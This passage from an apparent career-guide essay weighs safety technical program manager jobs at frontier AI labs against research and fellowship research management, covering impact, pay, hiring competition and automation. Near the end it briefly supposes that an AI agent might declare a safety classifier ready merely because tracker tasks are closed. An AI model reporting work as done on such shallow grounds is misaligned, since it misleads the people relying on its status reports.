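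One reply is that program management in this field usually requires an understanding of AI safety, unlike finance or legal work, as Zurek argues. Two equally organized people may also behave differently when a safety procedure threatens a launch date. One asks why a test result looks strange, while the other is satisfied once every task is marked complete. If so, most of a safety-minded TPM's counterfactual impact may come from a few such moments a year, which is plausible, but nobody has shown it. Someone who has spent ten years telling executives that a product isn't ready may well handle those moments better than a newcomer who cares more about AI risk.

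A TPM also mostly works on priorities that other people set. If a team's research is useless, saving it 24 hours a week achieves nothing. 80,000 Hours says senior generalists help to make strategy, but its examples are people like chief operating officers. TPMs have some influence without authority, since they decide which problems to raise and how to present them. They can also choose which team to join, and that may matter more than how well they run its meetings.

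The objection that smoother launches may speed up AI capabilities as well as safety is harder to answer. It applies most clearly to Anthropic's research TPM, who may help plan the computing power for training new models. But it can also apply to work on safeguards, because when a release is waiting for them, a TPM who gets them finished sooner also speeds up the release. For example, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company announced the delay in November 2026 to give researchers time to develop new protections. Johnson also reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

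Finishing safeguards early needn't be bad if they are as good as they would have been with more time. If a program manager finishes early by persuading everyone to accept weaker ones, she makes things worse. Defenders of safety work at labs often say that the company would release the model anyway, so it's better to have the protections ready. This is a good argument when the launch date is fixed, but a much weaker one when the company is prepared to wait.

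Commercial pressure can also defeat a good process. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, GovAI concluded that, on balance, it's better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That may be right, but it's discouraging for a program manager who would have relied on the old commitment. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes postpone a release for safety, but a program manager can't count on that. She can make sure executives hear about a problem while they still have time to act on it. She may also make the company's public reports more reliable, which matters because, as GovAI points out, they still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

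The value of this work depends on how much of the danger comes from poor execution. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that if the world mainly needs operational excellence and people who care about safety, Anthropic has some operations to fix but can probably manage it. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone". Someone with the more hopeful view should value safety TPMs highly. A pessimist would still want the bioweapons classifiers switched on, but wouldn't expect a better launch process to solve the main problem.

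Even someone who accepts the leverage argument might do more good outside a lab. Bergal thinks many people now joining larger organizations for technical or policy work, including Anthropic's safety teams, would have more impact by founding or helping to shape organizations that bring new talent into the field. Bergal admits to having no rigorous way to compare the two, and as a funder of such organizations may be inclined to favor them. The comment isn't about TPMs, but Bergal is looking for people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled or operationally strong, and many good TPMs would qualify. There is also better evidence of a shortage of good candidates for jobs running fellowships and events than for TPM jobs at labs. Someone who wants to be a TPM because of the leverage argument should probably apply for some of those jobs as well.

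## How does the path compare with research, and who gets in?

Many people who could become safety TPMs could also do research, or support researchers as research managers at fellowships. All three jobs involve the same kind of research, but the daily work is very different.

| | Safety TPM at a frontier lab | Research manager at a fellowship | Researcher or research engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily work | Getting several teams to finish related work on time | Meeting each fellow weekly; helping with plans, drafts and careers | Designing experiments, writing code, analyzing results |
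| Visible output | Mostly internal plans and decisions | Fellows' papers, occasionally as a co-author | Papers, blog posts and code |
| Feedback | Quick on deadlines, poor on whether anyone is safer | Within weeks, from the fellows | Often within days, from experiments |
| Later options | Program, operations and chief-of-staff jobs, in AI or elsewhere | Leading other research managers; running programs | Leading research; founding an organization; research management |

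The TPM column relies on job postings and some guesswork, since no safety TPM at a lab seems to have published a detailed account of the job.

A TPM who changes jobs depends more than a researcher on former colleagues to vouch for her. A researcher can show her papers, but a TPM's best work may be a launch where nothing went wrong, and Anthropic warns that some of its alignment TPMs' projects are confidential. TPMs may also get less recognition. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that the field rewards researchers more than other staff, even people who lead organizations, the reverse of most companies. This is Zurek's impression, not a measurement, but some of the salaries below fit it.

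### Choosing to support research

The closest first-hand evidence comes from three research managers at MATS who have described why they took the job. Daniel Filan did a PhD in AI, decided against a research career, and realized he had most enjoyed being around researchers and talking about their work. Jeffrey Heninger, a former plasma physicist who had also taught undergraduates, places the job between research and teaching. Avery Griffin first attended MATS as a researcher and later joined the staff, where he found it rewarding to watch anxious newcomers go on to publish good work. MATS was hiring research managers when it published these accounts, so it had little reason to include anyone who disliked the job.

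*About my Job* is a more detailed account by a research manager in London who previously spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. Each fellow gets a half-hour meeting a week and about an hour of follow-up, such as comments on a draft or help with a job application. MATS's research managers sometimes describe their strengths by dividing 15 points among four skills. This one gave six to people management, four to research supervision, three to project management and two to life coaching. A TPM at a lab would probably need much more skill in project management and wouldn't need life coaching.

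A research manager also works mainly for the fellow, while a TPM works for the program. If a fellow's project is failing, the research manager might help her choose a better one. A TPM might recommend launching without a lab team's project if it is going to miss the launch, even if the researcher hoped to see it used.

After a promotion, the London research manager spent less than half the week working with fellows. The rest went to managing other research managers and to internal projects, such as finding office space and setting up catering. Those projects were less rewarding than the work with fellows, though some may have done more good. This matters for anyone drawn to TPM work mainly by the contact with researchers, because a TPM's job consists largely of internal projects.

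MATS fellows estimate that research management helps them get 18% more done, on average. At that rate, a manager with six fellows would add 1.08 fellows' worth of work. Filan considers it plausible, but not obvious, that the numbers can be taken at face value. The fellows had to guess how they would have done without help. Many were also new to research, so an experienced team at a lab might gain much less from a TPM.

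A researcher can try this work without giving up research, because some fellowships hire research managers on contracts of about three months. A former contract manager who looked after six groups argues that the job can even speed up a research career. A manager with five groups sees how five mentors work and gets to know 15 to 20 junior researchers, while a researcher would need more than a year to take part in five projects. But the manager makes no progress on her own research during the contract, so someone with no first-author paper yet would probably benefit more from writing one. For someone considering TPM work, a contract is a fairly quick way to find out whether she likes spending her days on other people's projects, though it wouldn't show that she can run a launch across ten teams.

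### Pay

The figures here are annual base salaries, without equity or bonuses, which could change the comparison.

On alignment teams, research pays much more than program management. Anthropic's alignment TPM earns at most $290,000, while pay for its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* starts at $350,000. OpenAI's alignment program manager earns at most $240,000, slightly less than the minimum for its *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026).

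The pay gap is smaller for more technical TPM jobs. Anthropic's research TPM can earn up to $435,000, more than some of its alignment researchers. OpenAI's safeguards TPMs have the same maximum pay as its *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), although its *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* has a higher one.

Google DeepMind pays its safety TPMs a little more than its safety researchers but expects more experience. Its safety and alignment TPM job requires eight years, while *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three and *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) requires two. An early-career engineer may therefore qualify for safety research there years before qualifying for a TPM job.

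| Employer | Job | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment TPM | $210,000–290,000 |
| Anthropic | Safeguards TPM (infrastructure and evaluations) | $290,000–365,000 |
| Anthropic | Research TPM | $365,000–435,000 |
| Anthropic | Alignment research engineer or scientist | $350,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment program manager | $162,000–240,000 |
| OpenAI | Safety systems engineering TPM | $207,000–335,000 |
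| OpenAI | AI safety and safeguards TPM | $207,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment oversight researcher | $250,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment researcher | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Agent safety researcher | $380,000–500,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Senior safety TPM | $183,000–271,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and alignment TPM | $256,000–278,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Safety research engineer | $174,000–253,000 |
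| Google DeepMind | Safety research scientist | $174,000–253,000 |

Most of these ranges date from 2026, but Anthropic's research posting is undated and mentions Claude 4, a 2025 model, so its range may be out of date. Pay can also change fast. In March 2026, Anthropic advertised the research TPM job at $290,000–365,000, and the current range starts at $365,000, the top of the old range. Anthropic may have raised the pay, or it may now want someone more senior.

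Fellowship programs pay their staff less than labs do. MATS pays research managers $130,000–180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000–130,000 in London, and asks for two to five years of relevant experience. Senior research managers can earn up to $200,000 or £150,000.

### Competition

Research has a more visible way in than program management. The Anthropic Fellows Program, for example, pays people with strong technical backgrounds $3,850 a week in the US to spend four months on a safety project with a mentor. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers, and more than 40% received full-time offers. But those percentages cover only people who were admitted, and programs like this reject most applicants.

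*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which drew on data that Zurek had not yet published, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Someone who applied to five programs with a 3% chance at each would have about a 14% chance of getting at least one place if the decisions were independent. They aren't, since a strong candidate has better odds everywhere. There are also more places than the acceptance rates might suggest. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026.

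TPMs have no route into AI safety as clear as the one researchers have. TPMs may even help run a route for researchers, since Anthropic gives its Fellows Program as an example of the projects its alignment TPMs' team takes on.

A suitable applicant for a generalist job can easily be turned down, even when few of the hundreds of applicants are suitable. Suppose 400 people apply and five could do the job well. A quick first screening might keep 80% of the good candidates and 5% of the rest. That rejects one good candidate, and the employer then has to distinguish the other four from about 20 unsuitable ones in interviews. If the employer would rather leave the job empty than risk a bad hire, it may reject them all.

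One AI safety organization received 670 applications for a single special projects job. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 56 hours, and reviewers reportedly give some CVs only 30 seconds. AI-written applications make screening harder. Orosz (2026) spoke to more than 50 hiring managers, engineers and engineering leaders across the tech industry, and reports that employers have given up on inbound applications because so many are AI slop, and that personal networks help more than ever.

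### Why references matter

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. It found that employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from someone who had worked with the candidate and whose judgment they trusted. Ordinary academic references counted for little because, as the employers put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Senior staff have little time to supervise new people, so a hiring mistake does a lot of harm.

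One person conducted and analyzed all the interviews, and MATS presents the results as impressions, not statistics. MATS also chose which organizations to approach and concentrated on technical research. Because it runs a fellowship, it has an interest in concluding that employers value fellowships as a chance to observe people at work. The finding is still plausible, because hiring managers in the rest of the tech industry also have trouble judging candidates they haven't seen work.

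MATS also found that frontier labs often fill jobs putting safety research into products with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. An internal candidate for a TPM job would have a similar advantage, since she would already know which teams to talk to and how they work.

A smaller study looked at hiring for operations, program and research management jobs. The researchers contacted about 20 organizations and based their findings on eight responses. Most participants worked in governance or in field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and training them, so the study can't show how Anthropic or OpenAI chooses its TPMs. People most often got these jobs through personal connections. Open hiring rounds often brought few applications, or candidates who lacked what hiring managers call context, meaning knowledge of AI safety, its organizations and its debates.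 But one leader of a small research organization, who had just filled an operations job through a referral, didn't see hiring generalists as a major problem.

People in the field disagree about how long context takes to learn. Several participants thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks for most generalist jobs. One organization had hired someone with no AI safety experience who did that and made the organization much more efficient. A reader who had run a small AI safety group doubted that this could happen without a lot of individual mentoring. He also worried that an organization would later have to either block such people's promotion or put them in charge of strategy they didn't understand.

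How much a TPM needs to know about the field beforehand probably depends on the job. A good TPM could learn within weeks what a classifier does and who has to approve a launch, but learning to judge which of four alignment projects isn't worth finishing would take longer. OpenAI will accept an alignment program manager who doesn't know the field but can quickly learn whom to talk to and what people care about.

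Experienced outsiders can still struggle to get that chance. In follow-up interviews, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven reached a point where they no longer felt they could keep trying. The interviews can't be used to calculate a success rate, because most interviewees came forward after the first study and the researchers didn't separate those who had found work in the field from those still looking. At least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change. Unless you have substantial savings, it seems wiser to start looking while still employed.

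### Three ways in

A strong machine-learning engineer could go straight into research instead of becoming a TPM, since OpenAI doesn't require safety experience for its agent safety researchers. If she would rather coordinate projects, she can start in her current job by running a release that involves several teams. If she already works at a frontier lab, she could offer to coordinate one evaluation or safeguards project alongside her usual work. The safety team would then know what she's like to work with before it next has an opening.

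An experienced TPM from another industry can apply directly for safeguards jobs, where her record of difficult launches counts most. If she has no one in AI safety who can vouch for her, she could meet someone who can through a short contract with a safety nonprofit or a research management job. MATS encourages engineering project managers from tech companies to apply, though many would have to take a pay cut. She could also join a lab as a general TPM and try to transfer later, but she might spend years speeding up ordinary product releases without ever getting the transfer.

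A community organizer has a harder route to a lab. Running a university AI safety group gives her context and contacts but little evidence that she can follow a technical argument between two engineering teams. The best match is probably OpenAI's alignment program manager job, which can include fellowships, events and community programs, but OpenAI asks for at least four years of relevant experience. A fellowship or field-building organization is a more realistic first employer. Zurek, who had organized an effective altruism community, spent six months on the field-building track of the Astra Fellowship, with a mentor and time to build contacts, and still describes the road as "long and bumpy". Once hired, an organizer can look for more technical work. MATS, for example, has advertised a job handling its computing needs.

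### Will AI do the job instead?

AI agents can already do many of the tasks that take up much of a program manager's week. At OpenAI, the alignment program manager schedules meetings, writes first drafts, cleans up trackers and follows up on loose ends. OpenAI expects its safeguards TPMs to use AI to improve how programs run.

Suppose a TPM spends 15 hours of a 40-hour week on such tasks and agents take over 12 of those hours. She now needs 28 hours for the same programs, so seven TPMs could do the work of ten. Whether the other three lose their jobs depends on how much new work there is. If researchers use agents to run many more experiments, they may need more help with computing power and safety reviews. But if three researchers with agents can replace a team of 12, there are fewer people to coordinate.

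The people MATS interviewed thought AI might make experienced staff more valuable. Senior engineers were getting more out of AI tools than junior ones because they noticed badly designed code. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with good judgment who can work with others and direct AI systems. They also reported growing demand for people who manage projects across organizations.

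Something similar may be true of TPMs. An agent might report that a classifier is ready because every task in the tracker is closed, while an experienced TPM would ask whether anyone had tested it under peak traffic. But the interviewees were describing engineers, and AI agents have improved a lot since late 2025. A future agent may ask that question too. It would probably find it harder to persuade an engineering manager to delay a launch his team has worked on for months.

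Newcomers have more to worry about. People often learn program management by taking notes and chasing late tasks, and a company that gives that work to AI agents has less reason to hire junior program managers, so the experienced TPMs it needs in five years would have to learn the job elsewhere.

Hiring data don't settle the question. Ceipal, a recruitment software company, analyzed nearly 20,000 IT and engineering job postings and ranked project manager as the most in-demand role heading into 2026. But the analysis covers project managers in general, not TPMs at AI companies, and it predates most of the past year's progress in AI. Anthropic's research TPM posting is a more relevant sign. Anthropic has some of the best AI agents in the world, yet it updated the posting on November 30, 2026, and was offering higher pay than in March. It evidently still wants experienced TPMs, though it may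 need fewer than it would have without the agents.
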